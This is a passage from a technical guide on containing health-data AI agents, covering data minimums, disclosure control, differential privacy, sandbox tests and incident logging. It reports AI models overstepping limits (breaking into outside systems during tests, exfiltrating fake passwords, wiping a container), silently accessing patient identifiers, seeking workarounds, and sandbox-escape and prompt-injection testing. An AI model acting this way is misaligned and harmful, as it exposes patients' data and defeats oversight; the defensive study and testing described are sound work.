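The second model could also write its own plan, which would help catch planning mistakes. But two reasonable plans can give different answers to a vague question, so this would cause more false alarms. For common calculations, a function engineers have already tested is a better comparison than a second model. Running a second model also takes extra time and money, so a builder might reserve it for answers that could affect treatment.

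### A minimum amount of data

Sometimes the right answer is that there isn't enough data. How much is enough depends on the question. A weekly step total needs all seven days, but a monthly sleep average is still usable with some nights missing. AskWearables, built by Kodathala and colleagues, compares a measurement with the user's usual level only if it has at least 14 valid days of data from the same device. For steps, a day is valid if the device recorded data in at least 60% of 12 expected hours.

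An ordinary program should enforce the minimum, because a model may ignore a warning. In one test, AskWearables returned a total of 29,680 steps with a warning that the total covered only four of the seven days. Llama 3.3 70B reported it as the total for the week. According to Kodathala and colleagues, this was the most common kind of error with their product.

They also tested six models that anyone can download on data from real people. In 48 runs, the only correct response was that the data couldn't support an answer. The models gave that response 12 times when they read the full table, but only three times when they used AskWearables. The models may be more likely to repeat a figure that has already been calculated for them. If there is too little data, the orchestrator should withhold the figure and tell the user which days are missing.

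On the synthetic data, the leading models (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon) recognised all five unanswerable questions, with or without AskWearables. Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 3.1 recognised none of them from the full table, so a fixed minimum matters most for builders who run a smaller model locally.

If the minimum is too strict, the agent will refuse questions it could answer. Tests should therefore include both questions it should answer and questions it should refuse. *FastOMOP* (2026), which describes an agent for hospital databases, does this by adding 20 adversarial and 20 out-of-scope questions to its ordinary ones.

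A minimum also can't show whether the recorded days are typical. The sleep example has 24 nights out of 30, which is enough for the plan above. But suppose the user takes off her watch when she works nights, and sleeps only four hours afterwards. Her true average is then

(24 × 444 + 6 × 240) / 30 = 403 minutes

or 6.7 hours, which is below the recommended range. The script can't calculate this figure because the watch never recorded those six nights.

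### Showing the user what the answer covers

The user may know why data is missing, so the answer should show which data it used. For the sleep question, the app could display:

> You slept 7.4 hours a night on average over the 24 nights your watch recorded between 5 November and 4 December. The other six nights have no data.

The orchestrator should fill in the dates and counts from the calculation, because the model might leave them out or get them wrong. With these details, a user who meant November can see that the period is wrong, and one who works nights can see that the average may leave out her worst sleep. A GP who has about 90 patients with diabetes would notice if an average covered 212.

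The dates and counts can be right even if the script used the wrong column. Kodathala and colleagues report that the "sleep minutes" in PHIA's data are actually time in bed. If that also applies to Merrill and colleagues' published example, the user who averaged 7.4 hours spent that long in bed and slept for less. The app should therefore take the measure's name from a checked description of the column, so that it reports "7.4 hours in bed" when the watch recorded time in bed.

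## Checking what results reveal before they leave

A sandbox with no network access still has to return results. Health data can leak through those results, and a firewall can't prevent this. The checks needed on results depend on whether the records belong to one user or to many patients.

### What comes out of a sandbox

When a script finishes, the orchestrator collects some or all of the outputs in this table. It passes most of them to the model, and so to any outside company that hosts the model.

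| Output | How it can reveal too much | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Printed text | A script can print every row it has read | A tight length limit, and a fixed format for results |
| Tables | A row may describe one day or one patient | A maximum number of rows and columns |
| Charts | Each point may be one reading, and interactive charts often carry the data behind them | Plain image files, which the app can show without sending them to the model |
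| Error messages | Python may quote the value that caused the error | Passing on only the type of error, the line and the column name |
| Saved files | Some formats can hide copies of the records | Plain text and simple images only |
| Logs | They may copy all of the above and last much longer | The same access rules as the records, and a deletion date |

A limit on output length protects privacy only if it is low. *Sandbox*, the documentation for an agent that analyses research study data, gives a default limit of 200,000 bytes of printed text and 20 charts per run. One row with a date, a step count, a heart rate and the hours the device was worn takes about 24 bytes, so the limit would allow more than 8,000 rows, or 22 years of daily readings. This limit may be fine for stopping a runaway script, but an answer about average sleep needs only a few dozen characters.

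The same software checks that every file a script lists as its output is in the output folder. Without this check, a malicious script could list another file on the computer, and the orchestrator would release it.

### How much protection aggregation gives

Merrill and colleagues consider it a privacy advantage that PHIA's model generally receives aggregated results instead of raw data. This is an improvement on pasting the whole table into the prompt, since a daily table with 31 rows and ten columns would hold 310 values.

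But nothing in the design as they describe it forces a script to aggregate data, and many ordinary questions don't need aggregation. The answer to one of their sample questions, "What was my step count yesterday?", is a single raw reading. Another 18 of their 172 open-ended questions concern personal minimums, maximums and averages, and a maximum is also a single reading from one day.

An average of one person's readings is still health data about that person. Suppose a script averages a user's last three HbA1c results and returns 60 mmol/mol. Doctors usually diagnose diabetes at 48 or above, so the model's host can conclude that the user very probably has diabetes. Averaging results from 1,000 patients would obscure each patient's result, but these three results all came from the same user.

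Checking only the agent's final answer would miss much of what the model receives. In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) gave five models clinical tasks that didn't require patients' identities, and a tool that returned those identities. The 100 patient records were synthetic, with planted identifiers that the researchers could search for afterwards.

Three of the models called the tool unnecessarily, in 11.3% to 38.3% of trials. Under the strictest written policy, the rates fell to between 1.3% and 6.7%. In roughly 48% to 93% of those calls, no planted identifier appeared in the final answer, so a reviewer who read only the answers would have missed them. The unnecessary calls didn't clearly make the answers more complete.

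Claude Opus 4.8 never made an unnecessary call, and GPT-5.5 made none under the two strictest policies. For one of the other models, Lee and colleagues added a program that allowed the tool only for types of task that need identifiers. Silent access fell from 3.7% to zero, and the program blocked no necessary calls. The program had the correct label for every task. A real service would not always have that label, but in many apps the screen or button the user starts from identifies the type of task.

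The orchestrator should check each result before passing it to the model, and check the answer before the user sees it.

### One user's own data

A user is entitled to all her own readings, so the app has no reason to hide small counts from her. If she slept badly on one night last month, the app can tell her it was one night. The check is meant to limit what the model's host, the developer's staff and later readers of the logs receive.

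The orchestrator can do most of this checking by enforcing a fixed output format. For the sleep question, it could accept three named numbers (the average, the nights recorded and the nights missing) and discard everything else the script prints. For simple questions, the model doesn't need to see even those numbers. It can write "You slept {average} hours a night", and the orchestrator can fill in the average before sending the reply to the user. The model then can't assess whether the figure is healthy, although a fixed rule could add the recommended range.

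The model uses error messages to fix its scripts, but they can reveal personal data. "Line 6: the column hba1c contains text that is not a number" is usually enough, and it doesn't reveal the text. The orchestrator can safely include the text if it is on a list of common markers for missing data, such as "none" or "not worn", and withhold it otherwise.

The builder also has to decide how long to keep each copy. Scripts can contain personal details, but *Sandbox* saves the script from every successful run by default and keeps it indefinitely, with automatic deletion planned as future work. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in agents that handle data, point out that an agent's memory can also leak when something stored in one session surfaces in another. Deleting a chat should therefore also delete the results in the agent's memory, and the contract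 with the model's host should set a similar deadline for deleting the host's copies.

Users sometimes agree to have their results sent to a third person. For example, a user might ask for a summary for her fitness coach that gives her age only as a decade. The builder could put that limit in the prompt, but in *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)*, Fujita, Nishiyama and Sakuma (2026) found that none of eleven models reliably kept to such limits. Their test had 16,105 cases about places, ages, ethnicity and occupations.

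Indirect disclosures made up 62% of the violations. A model allowed to name only a person's country might mention California instead of San Francisco. A mention of forty-five years of work experience shows that someone is no longer young without stating their age. A filter that searches for the exact city or birth date would miss both. It is safer to replace the birth date with an age range such as "50 to 59" before the model writes the summary, though other details in the record could still reveal the person's age.

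### Small counts and the difference between them

When an agent works on many patients' records, the people who receive its results may have no right to learn about any one patient. But if a table shows that one patient aged 21 to 30 at a small clinic has heart disease, a colleague or neighbour may be able to guess who it is. *Disclosure control* means checking and altering results so that they don't reveal facts about identifiable people. Its simplest method is *small-count suppression*, which withholds any count below a threshold.

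Research environments set different minimum counts for the results they release. OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control* tells researchers who use its English health records to remove counts of 7 or fewer. UK LLC, a British research environment, rejects any output with a count below 10, according to its *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)*. It also rejects zeros, because a zero can reveal something about everyone in a group. OpenSAFELY generally allows zeros but warns about cases such as a table showing that no men in a certain age band used condoms.

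OpenSAFELY applies the same threshold to averages and to the data behind charts. It also advises against publishing maximums and minimums, since "the oldest patient is 103" describes one person. Researchers have to recalculate a table's totals after removing a small count, or a reader could recover the count by subtraction.

A threshold doesn't protect against someone who compares two permitted results. Suppose a clinic's agent withholds counts below 10 and answers these two questions:

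- How many patients have the condition? 12
- How many patients have the condition, leaving out anyone born on 14 March 1961? 11

Both counts pass, but subtracting them (12 − 11 = 1) shows that exactly one patient born on that date has the condition. Anyone who knows which patient is the only one at the clinic born on that date learns that patient's diagnosis.

Results can reveal a person's diagnosis without any bad intent. OpenSAFELY gives an example with two ordinary tables. The table for all patients shows 20 people aged 21 to 30, of whom 8 have heart disease. The table for men shows 19 people in that age group, of whom 7 have it. Subtracting the second table from the first shows that the only woman in the group has heart disease. These counts would have passed OpenSAFELY's earlier threshold, which removed only counts of 5 or fewer.

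Agents make such pairs more likely because they revise their queries and can rerun a study in seconds. An agent might count patients with a condition, notice that it missed a diagnosis code, and count again. The difference between the two counts is the number of patients who have only the new code, which may be very small. OpenSAFELY warns human researchers about this and says they may have to wait for the patient population to change before they rerun a study.

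Rounding to the nearest 5 hides the difference between the clinic's counts of 12 and 11, because both become 10. OpenSAFELY asks researchers to round this way after removing the small counts. Rounding is also why it raised its threshold for removing counts. When it removed only counts of 5 or fewer, a published 5 had to represent a true count of 6 or 7. Now the lowest published figure is 10, which can represent any count from 8 to 12.

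But rounding doesn't always hide the difference. True counts of 13 and 12 would become 15 and 10. A reader who knows that at most one patient has that birth date could then work out both true counts and the patient's diagnosis. One count in five lies just above a rounding boundary, so an agent that asks for enough variations will probably produce such a pair.

A builder can prevent many of these comparisons by limiting the filters. If the agent can select patients by ten-year age band but not by birth date, it can't ask the second question. The data service can also refuse any filter that removes fewer than ten patients. It should count everyone the filter removes, whether or not they have the condition. If it counted only those with the condition, a refusal would reveal that at least one of the removed patients has it.

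The number of results can also reveal information. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that removed protected business data before it reached an agent. The filter worked in nearly every trial, but in one the agent inferred protected information from the number of rows returned.

More elaborate methods protect sets of related tables. *iLBA* (2026) describes a software package that leaves enough uncertainty in published totals to stop readers from recovering small counts by subtraction. It protects only the tables it handles, so a figure that an agent has already released by another route could still reveal a small count. In their survey, Lahjouji and Colaco list leakage through combined results and inference across sessions as the two least protected risks. The data service should therefore keep a history of released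 results across all users and sessions.

### Differential privacy and its budget

*Differential privacy* deals with combined results by adding random noise to each one. *Private Queries with Sigma-Counting* (2025) explains the guarantee as a limit on how much one person's record can change the probability of any result:

Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ exp(*ε*) × Pr[*M*(*D′*) is in *S*]

Here *D* and *D′* are two versions of the database, one with a certain person's record and one without it. *M* is the calculation including its noise, *S* is any set of possible results, and exp(*ε*) is about 2.718 raised to the power *ε*. A smaller *ε* gives stronger privacy. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain patient is among those counted, one answer can raise that to at most 73% with *ε* = 1, or at most 52.5% with *ε* = 0.1.

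One person can change a count by at most 1, and the usual method draws the noise from a *Laplace distribution* with a scale of 1/*ε*. The noise stays within *t* of zero with probability 1 − exp(−*εt*), which reaches 95% when *t* is about 3/*ε*. The table shows the effect on two counts.

| Privacy parameter | Noise in 95% of cases | A clinic count of 12 | A national count of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
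| *ε* = 1 | Within 3 | 9 to 15 | 49,997 to 50,003 |
| *ε* = 0.1 | Within 30 | −18 to 42 | 49,970 to 50,030 |

With *ε* = 1, the comparison between 12 and 11 no longer reveals much, because the noise in the difference is typically larger than one patient. With *ε* = 0.1, the clinic's count is useless, but the national count is still accurate to within 0.1%. So differential privacy suits large populations much better than single clinics. It doesn't suit direct care at all, since a GP calling patients in for a blood test needs the exact list.

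Repeating a question weakens the protection. Suppose an agent asks for the clinic's count 100 times, and the service draws new noise with *ε* = 1 for each answer. The average of the answers will be within about 0.3 of the true count of 12 in 95% of cases, so rounding it to the nearest whole number almost always gives exactly 12.

In *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents*, Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in a related setting, where a user's agent adds noise to her medical values before sending them to an outside service. As the number of requests for each value rose from 1 to 16, the error in the service's best guess fell from 21.8% to 6.2%.

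One proposed defence against repeated requests is to add noise to each value once, store the noisy version and return it every time. The agent also calculates any derived figure, such as body mass index, from the noisy height and weight. Calculations on the noisy values reveal nothing more about the true ones, so asking again gives the service no new information.

Stored answers don't help when each question is new. The values of *ε* add up, so 300 questions with *ε* = 1 have a total of 300, which is no meaningful limit. The organisation that holds the data therefore sets a *privacy budget*, the largest total it will allow. If the budget is 1 and an agent divides it equally among 300 questions, each gets 1/300, and the noise on each count stays within about 900 in 95% of cases. That is enough noise to obscure any count at a typical hospital. More refined ways of adding up the losses reduce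 the noise needed, but they don't remove it.

An agent can easily ask 300 questions. It may run several scripts for each reply, including checks for missing values and retries after a crash, and every script that reads the real records uses up part of the budget. A person who knew about the budget would choose her questions more carefully.

*LAPRAS* (2026) describes a system that divides a fixed budget among questions it has predicted, questions it hasn't, and a reserve. The system stops answering when the reserve falls too low. This could end an agent's analysis halfway through, so before a long task begins, the orchestrator should tell the user how much budget is left.

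Many services would do better to use the privacy budget once, on a noisy table of patient counts for each combination of age band, sex and condition group. If each patient falls into only one cell, adding noise with *ε* = 1 to every cell uses a total of 1 from the budget. The agent can then use the table any number of times. Errors build up when it adds many cells together, and the table can't answer questions about anything it leaves out. The agent can develop other analyses on made-up records and use the budget only for the final run.

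Noise can also lead to wrong conclusions. If a noisy count is 9 in October and 14 in November, the model may report a rise when the true count was 12 in both months. The orchestrator should attach the likely range to every noisy figure and require the model to include that range in its answer.

### How research environments check results

Secure research environments combine such rules with human judgment. OpenSAFELY's *Permitted Outputs Policy*, last updated in October 2025, allows only aggregated results with small numbers removed. It also forbids results that could identify a doctor or a GP practice. Two trained checkers review every request.

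The Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) describes a process in which a researcher views the results inside the environment, applies disclosure control, and fills in a form that explains each file. Two checkers then grade every file as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected, and nothing leaves until both approve it. The checkers are experienced data scientists who have passed an exam in disclosure control. Like the researcher, they can't access the raw records.

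Their task is harder when a file contains more than it displays. Baragilly, Topham and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying patient-level data risks in trusted research environments*, used synthetic data to recreate three cases that staff at a Birmingham research environment had caught before any data left:

- A file that was supposed to contain an AI model's performance figures also contained the patient data used to train the model. The researcher had saved it in Python's pickle format, which can store whatever objects a program has in memory.
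- A trained model had kept some patients' records as part of its own structure. The values were on a different scale, but anyone with the group averages and spreads, which the researcher had also asked to take out, could have converted them back.
- A report in web page format had whole Excel files embedded in it as long strings of letters and numbers.

None of the software gave a warning, and file size was not a reliable guide. Baragilly and colleagues recommend exporting plain text tables with small numbers removed, and formatting the report outside the environment. This advice suits agents even better, because a model can produce an elaborate report in seconds and may lack information about what its charting library has stored inside.

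Trained models need a separate check before they leave the environment. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) cites recommendations from GRAIMATTER, a British project, that the environment's staff should do this check. An agent that only answers questions has no reason to export a trained model, so the orchestrator can block all such files.

### Whether checkers can keep pace with agents

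Human checkers can keep up with the requests that human researchers make. According to the Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023), the service received a little over 40 requests a month by late 2022. Checkers answered 49% of requests within two days and 91% within seven. In a sample of 75 reviews, about 55% took less than ten minutes.

An agent would overwhelm such a service if people had to check every result before the model could read it. If one researcher's agent ran 50 scripts a day and two checkers each spent ten minutes on every result, the checking would take almost 17 hours of staff time a day. Approvals would add nearly three weeks to a ten-step analysis if each took two days.

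If the environment hosts the model too, people need to check only what the researcher wants to take out. But the agent may still produce more tables than a person would, and a researcher who didn't write the analysis may struggle to explain them. Under its output rules, Northern Ireland's Honest Broker Service rejects any output that checkers can't easily understand (HBS, 2026). OpenSAFELY forbids excessively large requests and can suspend users who repeatedly break its rules. Both policies set sensible limits for researchers who use agents.

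Several British organisations are trying to automate part of the checking. The SACRO project (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs, 2023) produced a set of tools to relieve the bottleneck. DARE UK's *SOAR* describes a 14-month project in which the Office for National Statistics tested a semi-automated tool. The Office's research service may have more than 5,000 accredited users, and two people check every output. The UK Data Service's *SOCRATES* is a similar pilot that was due to finish in October 2026. Neither the SOAR page nor the SOCRATES page gives an error rate, so it is too early to rely on such tools without human review.

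Green reports that in SACRO's trials with real users, the tool didn't always run with older statistical software and couldn't interpret some commands. One command in the statistics package Stata both transformed the data and fitted a model, so the team asked users to do this in two steps. Agents may adapt to such restrictions more easily than people, because a static check can reject any script that uses a command the output checker doesn't recognise, and the model can rewrite the script immediately.

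Language models can also check outputs. *Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis* (2026) describes a system in which a compliance agent edits each report on a health insurance claim before release. A language model reviewed 100 of the released reports and judged 98 fully compliant with privacy rules. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 93% to 99.4%, and the reviewing model may have missed some of the same problems as the compliance agent. The system also stores the unedited drafts, so the details that the compliance agent removes still need protection.

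A model that reads one report at a time also can't detect when a count of 11 is harmful because another user received a count of 12 last week. Ordinary software with a record of past releases can detect this, and it can apply thresholds, rounding and file-type rules to every result in a fraction of a second. Checkers could then focus on requests that the software can't classify and on samples of those it has approved.

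The Czech national health system uses a slower arrangement that would also work with an outside model. *Implementation of a National Synthetic Data Infrastructure for Privacy-Preserving Analytical Workflows* describes how researchers write and test their database queries on synthetic records, and authorised staff then run them on the real ones. Before release, the staff suppress, combine or otherwise alter results for groups of fewer than ten people, and management must approve the final publication. An agent could make hundreds of attempts on the synthetic records without reducing any patient's privacy, and staff would need to run and check only the final version.

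## Testing the containment and monitoring it

A builder can choose good limits on a script's files, network access and output but run the service with some of them switched off. The agent still answers questions as before, so nobody notices. The builder should therefore test every limit with made-up records before admitting real ones, then keep monitoring for failures.

### Why settings need testing

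Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. The prompts described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models' machines connected. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that ran the environment knew this. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, in a note for organisations that deploy agents, points out that only additional monitoring revealed the open connection.

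In September 2026, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, so this kind of mistake had gone unnoticed for roughly half a year. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify that configuration before every evaluation.

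Anthropic also advises phrasing limits in a prompt as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. A false claim of this kind may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it reached were real. A health agent whose prompt describes the records as test data could make the same mistake about real patients.

Settings files can also fail silently. GitHub lets companies control its Copilot programming agents through a central file of rules. According to *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, a checklist from the consultancy Convective, GitHub released a tool on 25 September 2026 to check this file because malformed or unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced".

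A valid settings file may still not be in force everywhere. Copilot fetches the rules at sign-in and refreshes them hourly (GitHub, *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available*, 2026), so a running session may follow old rules for a while. The file also covered only some Copilot products at first. GitHub (2026) extended it to two more on 27 July and described any product outside the policy as a gap. A hospital should likewise list every place where its agent can run scripts, including developers' laptops, and test each one.

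### An acceptance test

An *acceptance test* is a fixed set of checks that a system must pass before it goes into use. For a health agent, the test should use the same software, settings and type of server as the live service, but with invented patients in the database.

*SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) offers a useful model for these tests. It uses 51 small Python programs that try forbidden or risky actions from inside a sandbox. Nineteen look for exposed information, 17 try to read or change files, eight try to connect to outside systems, and seven attempt dangerous operations such as filling the disk. On one working system, the tests largely confirmed the intended limits but found exposed environment variables, which are settings that sometimes contain passwords. Some failures don't matter, since a script may well need the time zone, for example.

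A health service needs additional checks for patients' records. The table gives a basic set.

| Attempt from inside the sandbox | Expected result | How to confirm it from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Read another patient's rows, or a column outside the extract | No data | The data service's log shows a refusal or no request |
| Open the orchestrator's settings or password files | The files don't exist in the sandbox | The list of folders that the sandbox can see |
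| Change or delete the extract | An error | The file is identical before and after |
| Contact a test server by each of the network routes described earlier | No connection | The test server received nothing, including name lookups |
| Use too much memory, disk space or time | The script stops, and the user sees a failure | The orchestrator passed on no partial result |
| Leave a file for the next session | The next sandbox can't find it | A search of the new sandbox |
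| Print a row of patient data | The orchestrator withholds it | The messages sent to the model's host |

The last column matters because a script may report a failed connection even though a DNS lookup left the sandbox, as happened in ChatGPT's Python environment.

A test can also pass for the wrong reason. If a script crashes because a library is missing, it never tries the connection, and the sandbox may seem to have blocked it. Andronchik and Lokhmakov therefore count an inconclusive check as neither a pass nor a failure. In one of their runs, the Daytona sandbox appeared to hide the server's list of disk partitions, but in the next it revealed the list. The earlier run passed only because a storage device left over from previous work made the list seen in the sandbox differ from the server's.

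A builder can guard against false passes by running the same tests on a copy of the sandbox with one limit removed. If the copy's network is open and the network test still passes, the test is broken. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a different use of planted faults in *SandboxEscapeBench*, which adds known weaknesses to containers to see whether AI models can find them. Capable models could.

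### Marker records

A *marker record* is an invented entry that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, such as a fictional patient with a random 20-character code in the notes. The builder puts a different code in each place that needs protection: another patient's row, a column outside the extract, the orchestrator's settings, and the extract itself. After the test, the builder searches for the codes in everything that left the sandbox, including messages to the model's host, answers, logs, crash reports and saved files. Any code found there shows where the data came from.

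A search for a marker's exact code misses compressed or encoded copies, and no marker can show that an average revealed a diagnosis. The builder should also check the size of each output. A sleep average that takes up 4,000 characters needs investigating even if it contains no marker.

A few markers can stay in the live database. Any script that reads one has probably got past a restriction. The data service has to leave markers out of counts and averages, or they will lead to wrong conclusions. Markers can also protect an investigation. When Anthropic staff discussed a working malicious prompt on Slack, someone pointed out that some of the company's own agents read Slack. The staff added a marker to the conversation so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

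### Test documents and escape attempts

The acceptance test should include documents with harmless hidden instructions. For example, a made-up laboratory report could contain an instruction to end the answer with the word "heron". If the word appears, the model followed the instruction. Another report could contain an instruction to send a marker to the builder's own test server, to test whether the sandbox blocks the attempt.

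If the model ignores every malicious instruction, the sandbox's limits remain untested. To test them, the builder can replace the model with a simple program that always makes the forbidden request. Ali and colleagues did something similar when they replayed attackers' requests as if an agent had obeyed all of them.

The model can also help find weaknesses in the sandbox. Anthropic recommends that evaluators have it inspect the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People should supervise the test closely and run it offline, ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic wrote this advice for organisations that test models with reduced safeguards, so a small wearable app may not need to go that far, though a hospital service with many patients' records has more reason to.

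Anthropic also warns that agents often look for workarounds when a task is impossible, so the test should include questions that the extract can't answer. The agent should tell the user that the data is missing and not search for it elsewhere.

The builder should repeat the whole test after every change to the model, prompt, libraries, sandbox, network rules or database permissions. A supplier may make changes without telling anyone. For example, a customer who tested AWS's code interpreter only on the day of its first fix for name lookups would have relied on a restriction that soon disappeared. A short version of the test can run whenever a sandbox starts. If a connection that should be blocked succeeds, the orchestrator should not load any records.

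### Comparisons of existing sandboxes

TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5*, published on 14 September 2026, compares four sandboxes for programming agents and reports that none blocked every attack. The company created a project with fake passwords and user data, placed more fake secrets outside the project folder, and told Claude models to escape. The tests covered six types of attack: reading a protected file, reading outside the folder, writing or deleting outside it, reaching the internet, sending data out, and running dangerous commands.

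| Sandbox | Built by TNG | What held | Weakness found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's built-in sandbox on macOS | No | Limits on writing files and gaining extra privileges | The agent could read widely, and it sent a file of fake passwords to an outside server |
| Nono | No | The write-up doesn't list individual successes | On Linux, it couldn't block one file inside a permitted folder, and network limits needed careful configuration |
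| OMAC | Yes | Limits on the password file, other folders and the network | None named |
| Docker container with a proxy | Yes | Limits on the network and the host's files | The agent had administrator rights inside the container and wiped its file system |

The two sandboxes that TNG built did best, which is a reason for caution. The write-up doesn't give the number of attempts or identify the attack that got past OMAC. OMAC also prompts the user to approve access, and users tend to approve almost everything. The Claude Code result is surprising because Anthropic says its sandbox denies network access by default. The settings may explain the difference, so a builder should test the exact configuration that patients or clinicians will use.

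Andronchik and Lokhmakov's comparison covers five other products and gives more detail about its methods. They ran 28 checks for information about the host computer, using each product's default settings. E2B and microsandbox revealed nothing, Arrakis revealed one item, gVisor two, and Daytona ten, including the serial numbers of the server's disks. These details can help an attacker identify the machine and its weaknesses, but they aren't patient data. The researchers decline to rank the products overall because operators face different threats. Neither comparison used health records, so neither can replace a service's own test.

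### What a clean result proves

Suppose a builder gives the agent 300 documents with hidden instructions and finds no leak. The true leak rate could still be above zero. If each attempt leaks with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no leaks is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The test rules out a rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. The Wilson interval, a standard method that Ali and colleagues use for their percentages, gives a slightly more cautious limit of 1.3%.

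| Independent trials with no leak | Highest plausible leak rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A 1% leak rate may be too high for a large service. If a service handles 20,000 sessions a month and one in 1,000 contains a hidden instruction, it faces 20 attempts a month. At that rate, it can expect two or three leaks a year.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real attacks. It doesn't cover attacks that nobody tried, and real attackers adapt to what they find. Running 300 copies of one document tests only one attack. Repetition helps to measure a model's behaviour, which varies from run to run, but a firewall that refuses a connection once will usually refuse it again. For fixed rules like a firewall's, the builder learns more by trying 30 different routes than by trying one route 300 times.

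*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes that a claim about a deployed system is only as strong as the weakest evidence it depends on. The claim that no patient's records can leave the sandbox depends on evidence about the network, the output checks and the logs. If a builder has tested the network thoroughly but never searched the logs for markers, the test results don't support that claim.

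### What to log

Because no test covers every attack, the service also needs a record of what happens in each session. That record can easily become another copy of the patients' data. A practical solution is to split the record into a general log that engineers can search and a restricted store with the same protection as the medical records.

| Event | General log | Restricted store |
|---|---|---|
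| Script | A fingerprint of the script and the checks it passed | The full script |
| Data touched | Codes for the tables and columns, the period and the number of rows | The extract, or what is needed to rebuild it exactly |
| Output | Type, size and recipient | The full output, for a limited time |
| Decision | Allowed or refused, which rule applied, and the rule's version | The user's question and any approval |
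| Connection attempt | Approved destination, or a code for a refused one, and the result | The full request |

The general log should identify sessions by random codes instead of patient numbers. Table names need codes too, because a name alone can reveal a treatment if someone can link the session to a patient. Fingerprints can also reveal data, because anyone who suspects that a short entry contains "HIV positive" can calculate the fingerprint of those words and check whether it matches. Mixing a secret key into each fingerprint prevents this.

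The most complete configuration of Ali and colleagues' gateway signs a record of every decision, including refusals, so that later tampering can be detected. Refusals are worth keeping because a series of them may be the earliest sign that an agent is trying to get around its limits.

Strong isolation makes monitoring harder. Many organisations run security software that checks each computer for suspicious programs. When companies evaluated Claude Cowork, their security teams found that this software couldn't detect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. A hospital should discuss this limitation with its security team before choosing a virtual machine.

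The orchestrator, the data service and the proxy can do much of the logging, since every script, query and permitted connection passes through one of them. Their logs are also safer, because a script that takes control of the virtual machine could alter any log kept inside it. But as Anthropic points out, if an injected instruction makes an agent send data through a permitted service, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Recording the size of the request and the receiving account gives an investigator more evidence.

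### Alerts and stopping a session

Some events should never happen, so a single one justifies an alert. Examples are a marker found outside the sandbox, a successful connection from a sandbox with no network access, and a request for data on a patient other than the one the session is for. Other events should trigger an alert only when their number passes a threshold. One refused connection is weaker evidence of a problem than twenty, because a harmless library may try to check for updates. The builder can reduce such false alarms by turning off update checks in the sandbox's libraries.

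After the incidents in its security tests, Anthropic built a live monitor that looks for attempts to escape and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic tested its live monitors on the incidents and found that they caught the behaviour reliably. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious incident, because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A health service should therefore base its alerts on what the agent did, regardless of the agent's explanation.

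When a serious alert arrives, the orchestrator can respond in this order:

1. Cancel the session's token, so that the data service refuses further queries. In Cowork, this doesn't affect the user's own login.
2. Cut any remaining connections and stop passing output to the model.
3. Pause the sandbox and save its memory and disk in encrypted form.
4. Tell the user that the session has ended because of a fault, and alert the person on duty.
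5. Look for other sessions that read the same document or used the same settings, and pause those too.

Step 3 conflicts with the usual advice to delete each sandbox and its encryption key at the end of a session. The alert should suspend that deletion automatically, or the evidence may disappear before anyone can look at it.

If a password or key may have leaked, a health service needs to know what it gives access to. In September, GitHub (2026) added a feature that exports a list of all credentials with access to a company's account, including their permissions and when each was last used. Security teams can match the list with the activity log. The service needs a similar list for its databases and outside services so that it can quickly cancel the right keys.

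### Judging whether a breach occurred

Suppose an alert shows that a script run by a GP's agent contacted an unknown server. The agent's extract held 212 patients' results, about 5,000 characters of text. If the proxy's log shows that only 300 characters left the sandbox, the script probably didn't send the whole extract, but it could have sent several patients' results. The saved script and the contents of the request may show which ones.

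To reach a conclusion, the investigator needs the document that may have contained the instruction, the user's question, every script and output, the extract, the messages to the model's host, and the logs from the proxy and data service. The clocks on these systems have to agree, or nobody can put the events in order. The service also has to keep a record of the exact settings and software versions in use at the time. Singh and colleagues give a comparable example from robotics, where a complete record of forces may not support a safety claim if the sensor's calibration file is missing.

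Without this evidence, the organisation may have to assume that all 212 patients' results leaked, which affects whom it contacts and any legal duty to report the breach.

When a health service searches past sessions for incidents, it should include those it believes were sealed off from the internet, because that belief may be wrong. Anthropic began with about 141,000 test runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, but it overlooked others that also had a connection. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged. The wider search found no further incidents of similar severity.

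Anthropic identified the January incident in August. A service that deletes all its logs after 90 days couldn't have investigated an incident that old. Keeping every patient's results for a year would create a new risk, but the general log holds little health data, so the service can keep it much longer than the restricted store.

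## What published and deployed systems do now

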